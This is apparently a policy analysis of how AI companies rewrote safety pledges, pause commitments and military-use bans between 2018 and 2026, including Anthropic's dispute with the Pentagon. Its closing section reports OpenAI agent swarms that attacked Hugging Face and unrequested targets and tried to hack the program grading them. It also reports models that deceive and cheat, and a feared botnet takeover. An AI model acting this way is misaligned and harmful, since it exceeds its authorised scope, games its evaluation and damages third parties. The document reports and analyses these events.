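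| Future safety work | Requirements tied to danger levels | A public list of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

The new policy also sets out what Anthropic must do if it concludes that AI systems like its own impose a high risk on the world but continues, partly because other companies would impose the risk anyway. It must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to bring about regulation. If the argument about competitors played a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must both approve. Under the 2023 policy, the same finding about its own models would have required Anthropic to stop.

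Anthropic attributed the change to a *collective action problem*, in which the result depends on what every company does but each controls only its own actions. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would "set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

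Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that stronger models are released before the results are ready. The company therefore had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the later safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that security against the most capable attackers was "currently not possible".

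Williams and Freund report another justification, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find danger. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced a very expensive pause, so staff had a reason to conclude that it hadn't. Any promise has this weakness if whoever made it also judges whether its condition has been met. But the company could also have addressed the problem by letting an outsider make that judgement, rather than by removing the promise.

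### When Anthropic would still delay

The promise to delay while Anthropic is clearly in the lead comes from an appendix on competitors, which also covers two other situations. The first row below applies once Anthropic has or is about to have a "highly capable" model, and the second applies once it has one. The last two rows follow from what the appendix leaves out.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
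|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all who have such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| Strong evidence that one has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
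| At least one is close and has weaker protections | No promise to delay |
| Too little to tell | No promise to delay |

The fourth row covers a Chinese company that is a few months behind and has weaker safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in this situation, which is the one advocates of racing fear most. The second row requires evidence about every competitor near the frontier, so one careless or secretive company anywhere in the world would release Anthropic from that row's commitment. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

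Later versions kept this structure. In April 2026, after questions from readers, Anthropic added the statement about pausing in other cases, which it described as a clarification. Later that month it let the trust request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped guaranteeing fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance and guaranteed them to at least 200 employees instead, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

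The definition of "highly capable" changed more. In February, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. By July, it could qualify by replacing the research staff or by dramatically speeding up AI progress, now defined as doubling its rate, plausibly through automated research. If effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, doubling the rate would mean two years' normal growth in one year, or about 81-fold (9 × 9).

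In the July version, Anthropic also decided that a large speedup from AI would not count under the second route if something else slowed research down and progress stayed level, since the trend might simply continue. On that reading, AI could do a very large share of the company's research without triggering a duty to delay, as long as it couldn't replace all the researchers.

### Whether China was the reason

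Neither version 3.0 nor the announcement names China. Anthropic referred instead to "competitors" and "other AI developers". It mentioned states mainly as actors that might steal model weights or use AI for weapons, not as rivals whose progress would justify relaxing a rule. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also named no country in his remark to Time about competitors "blazing ahead". Only the first version offered a rival state as a reason for loosening the rules, and it allowed the narrowest exception of any version.

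On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold for doing a junior researcher's work. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it liked. The timing therefore makes the company's own progress towards its thresholds a more obvious trigger for the rewrite than anything China did that month.

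China may still have mattered indirectly. One of Anthropic's reasons was that policy had shifted towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth", leaving little federal interest in safety rules. In Washington, competitiveness largely means competing with China. If fear of China made regulation less likely, and the lack of regulation made pausing alone look pointless, then belief in a race weakened the promise through government policy, regardless of what Anthropic's executives believed. Given what Amodei has written about authoritarian states, people at the company may also have been thinking about China even though the policy document doesn't mention it. But the documents show only that Anthropic cited competition as a reason, without citing a rival state.

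### Whether Anthropic broke its word

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of breaking promises that people had relied on. Mowshowitz didn't think Anthropic should have paused merely because it had once said it would, and thanked it for admitting the change in advance, but argued that breaking a promise does harm even when breaking it is right. Mowshowitz also argued that Anthropic had made future agreements harder, both among companies and between companies and governments.

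The best evidence for the charge is earlier statements by Anthropic's staff. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions "are very clear", quoted the sentence promising a pause, and called such criticism lazy. He also pointed to Anthropic's promise to define the next stopping point before reaching ASL-3, a promise the company dropped in March 2025. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled employees saying they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. The present policy is close to the opposite, since it makes such protection a recommendation to the industry.

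Hubinger later argued that the policy had stated clearly where the lines were without claiming that they wouldn't move. Mowshowitz found this convincing as a reading of the original comments, but said people had accepted Anthropic's work at the frontier partly because they thought the company would stop if the safeguards fell behind.

Something similar had happened before. Ruben Bloom, who also works on LessWrong, remembered Anthropic employees saying in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic later pushed it. The company seems never to have published that commitment, so it is hard to say what would have counted as breaking it. The scaling policy was an improvement because critics could at least compare its versions line by line.

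Anthropic answered that the policy was always meant to be a "living document". It said it could have made compliance easy by defining the higher levels loosely, but that this would have defeated their purpose. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, wrote more directly that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like", and called this sad.

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first but became more positive. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, falling behind. It could keep the promise but use the exit when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the danger was small even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, but worried that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause less alarm than an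 actual pause, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the extra openness.

Part of Williams and Freund's reassurance is that the old promise was always conditional because it had an exit clause. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic did not use that clause. In the policy's second version, the clause applied only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without safeguards, and Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The company instead replaced the policy with one that needs no such clause. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and lower them if others were careless, but it now starts from weaker ones and raises them if others are careful or far behind.

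Judging by its text, the promise was rewritten before it bound the company, however much trust the change may have lost. Mowshowitz argued that a company should say from the start if its commitment depends on what others do, which would also have given other companies more reason to join.

### OpenAI's Charter and its competitor clause

Under OpenAI's oldest promise, a close rival would be a reason to stop. In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter said a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

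The Charter's promise does not cover a rival state that OpenAI distrusts, because OpenAI decides which projects share its values. Applying the promise to domestic rivals is more awkward. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and Anthropic has always presented itself as the safety-conscious company. Anyone who accepted both claims might have thought Anthropic met the Charter's condition. OpenAI has not announced that any rival meets it. The Charter was still on the company's website in 2025, but it gives outsiders no way to make OpenAI address the question.

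OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework. In the first version, of December 2023, the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. It promised to release a model only if the rating, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, and to develop a model further only if the rating was high or lower. In April 2025 it revised the framework and added a competitor clause. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, on four conditions:

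1. It first confirms rigorously that the risks have actually changed.
2. It publicly acknowledges that it is making an adjustment.
3. It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
4. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. In one respect, the clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied even if a rival was only about to cross a threshold. OpenAI has to wait for a rival's release, so believing that China is catching up would not be enough.

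Once a release has happened, however, the last two conditions are easy to meet. Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of a model with dangerous abilities. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the weights. OpenAI could then argue that a somewhat less guarded model of its own adds little to the existing danger. Almost any safeguards it kept would also be more protective than none. The second condition would restrain OpenAI the most, because a public announcement would invite others to dispute its argument.

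In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. The processes in the newer document apply mainly to released models. They cover internal models only in some cases, where the danger is that a model gets around human oversight.

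### Google DeepMind and the promises made in Seoul

Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, was more flexible than Anthropic's policy. If a model reached a warning threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would either pause development or deployment or take other steps, such as running more precise tests. In the February 2025 version, Google DeepMind said that some safeguards would do society little good unless every developer of such models adopted them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others did the same.

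Anthropic made much the same division a year later. Google had less to take back because it had promised less. Semafor reported that, around the time of Anthropic's rewrite, the chief executives of both companies suggested that no single company could slow down without regulation.

Both companies had meanwhile signed a joint pledge with no competitor clause, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies agreed to it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. However, the pledge is voluntary, and the companies choose their own thresholds.

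Anthropic lists the Seoul commitments among those related to its scaling policy, but version 3.0 of that policy is hard to reconcile with the promise made in Seoul. A company that promises not to develop a model with intolerable risks cannot justify going ahead by pointing to similar risks from competitors, unless it decides that what is tolerable depends on what competitors do. The pledge doesn't clearly forbid that reading, but few people who heard it in 2024 would have understood it that way.

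Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI were the three Chinese companies among the 20 Seoul signatories. Williams and Freund count 12 companies with safety frameworks. METR's December 2025 list also has 12, all of them Seoul signatories and none of them Chinese. The other five signatories missing from METR's list came from the United States, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, so Chinese companies were not the only ones that failed to publish a framework. A company that has not published one may still take precautions. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had not signed, published its own framework in July 2025.

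The missing Chinese frameworks still matter because the second promise to delay in Anthropic's appendix applies only if the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk. Moonshot and DeepSeek, whose models have come closest to the American frontier, never signed the Seoul commitments. Unless such companies publish more about their safeguards, Anthropic is very unlikely to have the evidence that would oblige it to delay until its own safeguards match theirs.

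### Whether a pause ever came due

None of these companies is known to have reached the point at which it had promised to pause before it changed the promise.

| Promise | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: strengthen safeguards at ASL-3 | Kept, at what the company called a reasonable cost |
| Anthropic: define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Rewritten before it bound |
| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Rewritten before it bound |
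| OpenAI: stop competing with a safety-minded rival near AGI | Never tested, on OpenAI's apparent reading |
| OpenAI: the 2023 limit on further development | Rewritten before it bound |
| Google DeepMind: hold back a model or take other steps | Never tested, as far as outsiders can tell |
| Seoul: publish a framework by February 2025 | Kept by some signatories and broken by others |
| Seoul: do not develop a model with intolerable risks | Never tested, as far as outsiders can tell |

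No row has the outcome "released by its own terms". The competitor clauses got most of the criticism, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have announced using one. Rewriting a policy is simpler because it requires no evidence about rivals. The timing is clearest in OpenAI's case, because it had rated no model above medium before it revised the framework in April 2025.

Anthropic did break some smaller promises. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, that some tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to give the promised sixfold margin. It judged that these lapses had posed little risk. It then extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could yet measure it reliably.

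It is harder to judge how close Anthropic came to a pause in February 2026. Under version 2.1, if it could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it. The admission about Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that Anthropic would soon have had to do this. But crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause by itself. Anthropic would have had to explain how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims, and it had already published a report on that risk. The promise would have constrained Anthropic at the next thresholds, which required safeguards that it had never fully defined and had come to think it could not build alone.

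## AI companies' bans on military use

An AI company gives up less by banning military use than by pausing, because it loses only part of one customer's business and its researchers can keep working at full speed. OpenAI, Meta and Google nevertheless loosened their bans between January 2024 and February 2025. Meta and Google justified the change by citing competition between states, but Anthropic did not cite it when withdrawing its promise to pause. In 2026, Anthropic kept two use restrictions despite the US government's threats to punish it for them, even though its chief executive also believes that democracies must stay ahead of China.

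### Google and Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI, some of it from Google, to analyse drone footage. In April 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a petition asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work. Dozens resigned the next month, according to Kelleher's *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), though other reports at the time said about a dozen. Google then confirmed it would not renew the contract. Days later it published its AI principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* recounts.

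Under the principles, Google would not design or deploy certain kinds of AI, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury" and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms". Google added that it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Bergen's *Google pledges not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* pointed out that this left its cloud business free to pursue other military contracts. The pledge may not even have ruled out Project Maven, since software that picks out objects in drone footage does not injure anyone directly.

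On 4 February 2025 Google replaced these principles with new ones that had no such list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They also gave reasons unrelated to rivals, such as the spread of AI into everyday life and the growing number of international standards. They did not mention the pledge they were removing, according to an AFP report in Fortune (2025). Google now promises to respect international law and human rights and to assess whether a project's benefits "substantially outweigh potential risks", so it can consider weapons projects that it once ruled out.

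The timing fits a belief that a rival state was close, but it fits other causes equally well. On 20 January the Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model, which soon caused American technology shares to fall sharply. Pichai attended President Trump's inauguration the same day. The announcement also came just before Google's parent company reported disappointing earnings (Kollewe, *Google owner drops pledge not to use AI for making weapons*, 2025). The earnings timing probably means little, since a weapons pledge can hardly have affected one quarter's results.

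Revenue and relations with the government explain why Google dropped its pledge better than fear of losing the race does, unless Google's leaders thought their models were much better than anything else the Pentagon could buy. Keeping the pledge would have done little to help China, because the pledge did not slow Google's research and the Pentagon could buy AI for weapons elsewhere. But Google would have lost contracts and perhaps goodwill in Washington. Hassabis may still have meant what he wrote. Ten days later, Axios (2025) published an interview in which he warned that AI becomes harder to keep safe the more it turns into a race.

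### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". OpenAI then rewrote the policy and removed the words "military and warfare" without announcing the change. The new version still told users not to harm others and gave developing or using weapons as an example, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported.

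OpenAI first said it wanted a clearer policy, and later added that it wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission". It was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it was unclear whether the old policy allowed such work. On a strict reading of "military", OpenAI was already breaking its ban before removing it.

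None of these explanations mentions a rival state. OpenAI did cite one in December 2024, when it agreed to help Anduril, an American weapons company, defend against drones. The two companies said in their announcement that the race between the United States and China made this a pivotal moment. In June 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI's leaders may have worried about China all along, but they dropped the ban 11 months before they used the race to justify a weapons partnership. The wish to work with the government better explains why they dropped it.

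Two outside experts told The Intercept what the new wording would allow. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought a company that banned only weapons could still support the systems around them, such as command and control. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineer at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, thought the policy now emphasised legality over safety, and pointed out that developing weapons is often lawful. The distinction between legality and safety became central to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic two years later.

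### Llama and the Chinese army

Meta's Llama models were open-weight, but their terms prohibited military use. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had used an early Llama model to build a chatbot for military intelligence. Meta replied that the army had no permission to use its models.

Three days later, Meta announced that it was opening Llama to American defence and national security agencies and to contractors such as Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It soon extended this exception to a few close allies but kept its ban on military use for everyone else. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued that it was in America's interest for American open models to succeed over Chinese ones.

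Meta's ban on military use would restrain a company like Lockheed Martin, which would comply with the licence, but it could not stop a Chinese laboratory that had already downloaded the weights. Meta had a better argument for dropping its restriction than Google or OpenAI had, because a rival's army was demonstrably using the same product. But that army's use of the model was at least as good an argument for keeping the weights of stronger models private, which would have limited both armies.

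Meta had its own reasons to prefer the first conclusion. Critics in Washington were arguing that open models helped China, and Meta wanted to show that they helped America. Meta gave Llama away, so direct revenue explains little of the change, and there is no sign that the government had demanded it. Meta could not have signed up so many contractors in three days, so the decision must have come before the Reuters report, though the report may have affected when Meta announced it.

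### What the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic

Anthropic, unlike OpenAI before 2024, never tried to bar military use of its models. Its rules allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and even for offensive cyber operations, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The rules had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. In July 2025, with the limits in place, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

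That autumn the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to drop those two. On 9 January 2026 the department's head, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The dispute intensified again over Claude's use in a military raid. Fortune (2026) reported that an executive at Palantir had taken an inquiry from Anthropic as disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing concerns about any operation.

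At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a supplier whose products might expose the military to spying or sabotage. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that, by making both threats, the department was treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

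### Why Anthropic refused

Amodei said on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. He opened *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) by affirming the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He added that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that figure is right, the company had already given up more revenue by acting on its belief in an AI race than the Pentagon agreement was worth.

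His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that today's models are too unreliable to control them. He thought such weapons might "prove critical for our national defense", and Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable. The restriction is therefore likely to weaken as the models improve, and a rival's success with such weapons could add to the pressure to loosen it.

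The objection to mass domestic surveillance does not depend on technical progress in the same way. Amodei wrote that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can combine them into a picture of anyone's life. Some of this may be legal, so a promise to obey the law did not satisfy him. Mass surveillance of Americans would also do little to keep the United States ahead of China, and it would damage the freedoms that Amodei wants to protect by staying ahead. On this issue, belief in a race gave Anthropic a reason to keep its commitment, as it had given Szilard a reason to keep fission research secret.

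Anthropic's new scaling policy, which dropped the promise to pause, took effect on the day of the meeting with Hegseth. Within three days, the same leaders, with the same view of China, had given up that promise but kept the company's use restrictions. Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by pausing, while it lost money and the government's favour by keeping the restrictions. This is what one would expect if the fear of falling behind China or OpenAI mainly threatens promises that slow development.

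Refusing may also have helped Anthropic recruit and keep staff, since most machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 strongly opposed work on lethal autonomous weapons. But the government's threats gave the company a powerful commercial reason to agree.

### The penalties and the courts

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. That day Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was much narrower. According to Amodei's *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts.

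The government had never before designated an American company a supply chain risk, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic kept its promise at a cost, but not a crippling one, since it was preparing to go public by September.

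The department had relied on two separate laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling in 2026 | March: blocked the designation temporarily | April: refused to suspend the designation |
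| Main ruling in 2026 | August: found the designation unlawful | September: upheld the designation by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. The government's only justification for its three actions against the company was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after taking two of them. Officials backed away from their claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its software after delivery, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. That left only the claim that they could not trust the company. Lin noted that the defence department had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the penalties, telling it "we are very close here". She also said the department was free to buy its AI from someone else.

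The appeals court in Washington was more deferential. In April it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that an unpredictable model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September he wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to see Claude as a security risk under the law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

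The Pentagon has a reasonable argument about dependence. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), a statement for a think tank close to the administration, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. It objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of a product that missions depend on, because commanders then cannot be sure what they may do with it. This would justify choosing another supplier, but it is a much weaker reason for penalising Anthropic's work with other defence contractors, particularly as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude.

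On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted in November that the court would probably agree. For now the designation under the second law stands. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026), though Lin's August ruling records that the government was discussing sensitive work with Anthropic on its newer model, Mythos.

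In this case, the pressure came mainly from the company's own government rather than from a rival state. At the February meeting, Hegseth complained about who controls the military's tools, and in April the appeals judges had the conflict with Iran in mind.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day Trump and Hegseth announced the penalties against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two red lines as Anthropic, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. The two companies' limits differ mainly in how they work.

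| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | Claude's rival may not independently direct them where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
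| Enforcement | Contract terms only | Contract terms, OpenAI's own safety software, cloud-only access and cleared staff |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on what the law and the department require, the same weakness Khlaaf saw in its 2024 policy. OpenAI says the contract fixes those standards as they were when it was signed. But the published clause gives a date only for the directive on testing such weapons, not for the requirement for human control. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* argues that the surveillance protections were also weaker than OpenAI claimed.

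OpenAI's technical safeguards are stronger than Anthropic's were. OpenAI keeps its model in the cloud, which makes the model hard to build into a weapon that must work without a connection, and it can run software that looks for forbidden uses. An enforceable limit may restrain the Pentagon more than a strict one that nobody can monitor, even if the enforceable limit has a loophole.

On 2 March, after a weekend of criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added to their contract a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with data bought from companies. Amodei had singled out bought data four days earlier. They also agreed that intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate contract. The Pentagon still had access to AI after Anthropic's refusal, but the refusal probably helped to improve the terms on which OpenAI supplied it.

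OpenAI gave two reasons for signing. It wanted to calm relations between the Pentagon and AI companies, and it thought the military needed strong models because "potential adversaries" were increasingly using AI. Anthropic held the same belief about adversaries but refused to sign, so that belief alone cannot explain why OpenAI accepted. OpenAI's greater willingness to rely on existing law and the chance to replace a competitor explain more of its decision.

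### What employee protest achieved

The Google protest of 2018 remains the clearest success for employees. It ended the company's part in Project Maven and led to a written pledge that lasted almost seven years. Giving way was easier for Google's leaders because the contract was small by the company's standards and thousands of employees had objected. The Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers, including Palantir, so the protest mainly changed which companies did the work.

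Later protests at Google achieved less. In April 2024 the company dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking it to end its military contracts. Google kept the contracts, and in February 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge.

In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in the Washington appeals court supporting Anthropic, a competitor, against a government that their own employers wanted as a customer. The court ruled against Anthropic. Employees could not pressure the Pentagon by threatening to stop work, as they could with Google in 2018.

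## The slowdown announced in 2026

Less than seven months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, Dario Amodei called on the whole AI industry to slow down. By the end of November, Anthropic had postponed its next big training run and OpenAI had twice interrupted a big run of its own. Chinese models were only months behind throughout, so the slowdown is the closest thing yet to a real-world test of whether companies will accept more restraint while they believe a rival state is close.

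### From January to September

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, according to Semafor. In a May paper on competition with China, Anthropic wrote that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment".

The company doubted that it could do much good by pausing alone. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, Anthropic had argued in an earlier report that a pause would be worthwhile only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped on the same terms, with effective verification. In practice, both the United States and China would have to take part.

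OpenAI was the first laboratory to stop any work. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the company halted development of its models in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that it had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. On 11 September, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) described a staff meeting at which Sam Altman discussed slowing down jointly with rival laboratories. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, and a company with such a shortage gives up less by training more slowly.

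### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day, giving two reasons for wanting AI to slow down. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

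Nobody was hurt, and the attack did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet through a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He also said the problem wasn't unique to OpenAI, since Anthropic and others had had similar but less severe incidents.

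Neither reason concerned China. Amodei had raised his estimate of the danger from American AI but still thought a Chinese victory would be terrible. We would expect this if people weigh the two harms against each other, and it shows that believing a rival is close does not make them ignore evidence about accidents.

Amodei had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023. He thought nobody could have used the extra time well, because learning about dangerous AI from the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 the models could deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers had something to study. He thought even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

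Anthropic promised to take only one of his three steps unilaterally, which was to embed evaluators. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine the training process as well as finished models. Nobody could verify a later promise to slow down without such evaluators, though they do not slow a company down by themselves. The second step, coordination among companies in democratic countries, would partly need the government's help because it might otherwise be illegal.

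The last step would be an agreement with China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He thought an agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. But he argued that a country would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

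### The replies from companies and Washington

Altman called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before dealing with safety. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, replied that "Dario is right". According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the leaders of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

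These executives gave up very little by agreeing in public. Leicht and Singer pointed out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that the companies had not settled what a slower pace would mean, such as whether to limit computing power or the abilities of their models. Leicht also warned that if one major developer refused to join, the danger would be almost as great as before.

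President Trump opposed the idea from the start. He posted that whoever wins AI, wins, and later told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes". He said critics wanted to stop American progress because "we're leading China by a lot". Advocates of racing usually argue that America cannot slow down because its lead is short, but Trump used a long lead to reach the same conclusion. If short and long leads are both reasons not to slow down, the size of the lead doesn't decide the matter.

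In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but he objected to letting the industry police itself, particularly when led by the company that was winning.

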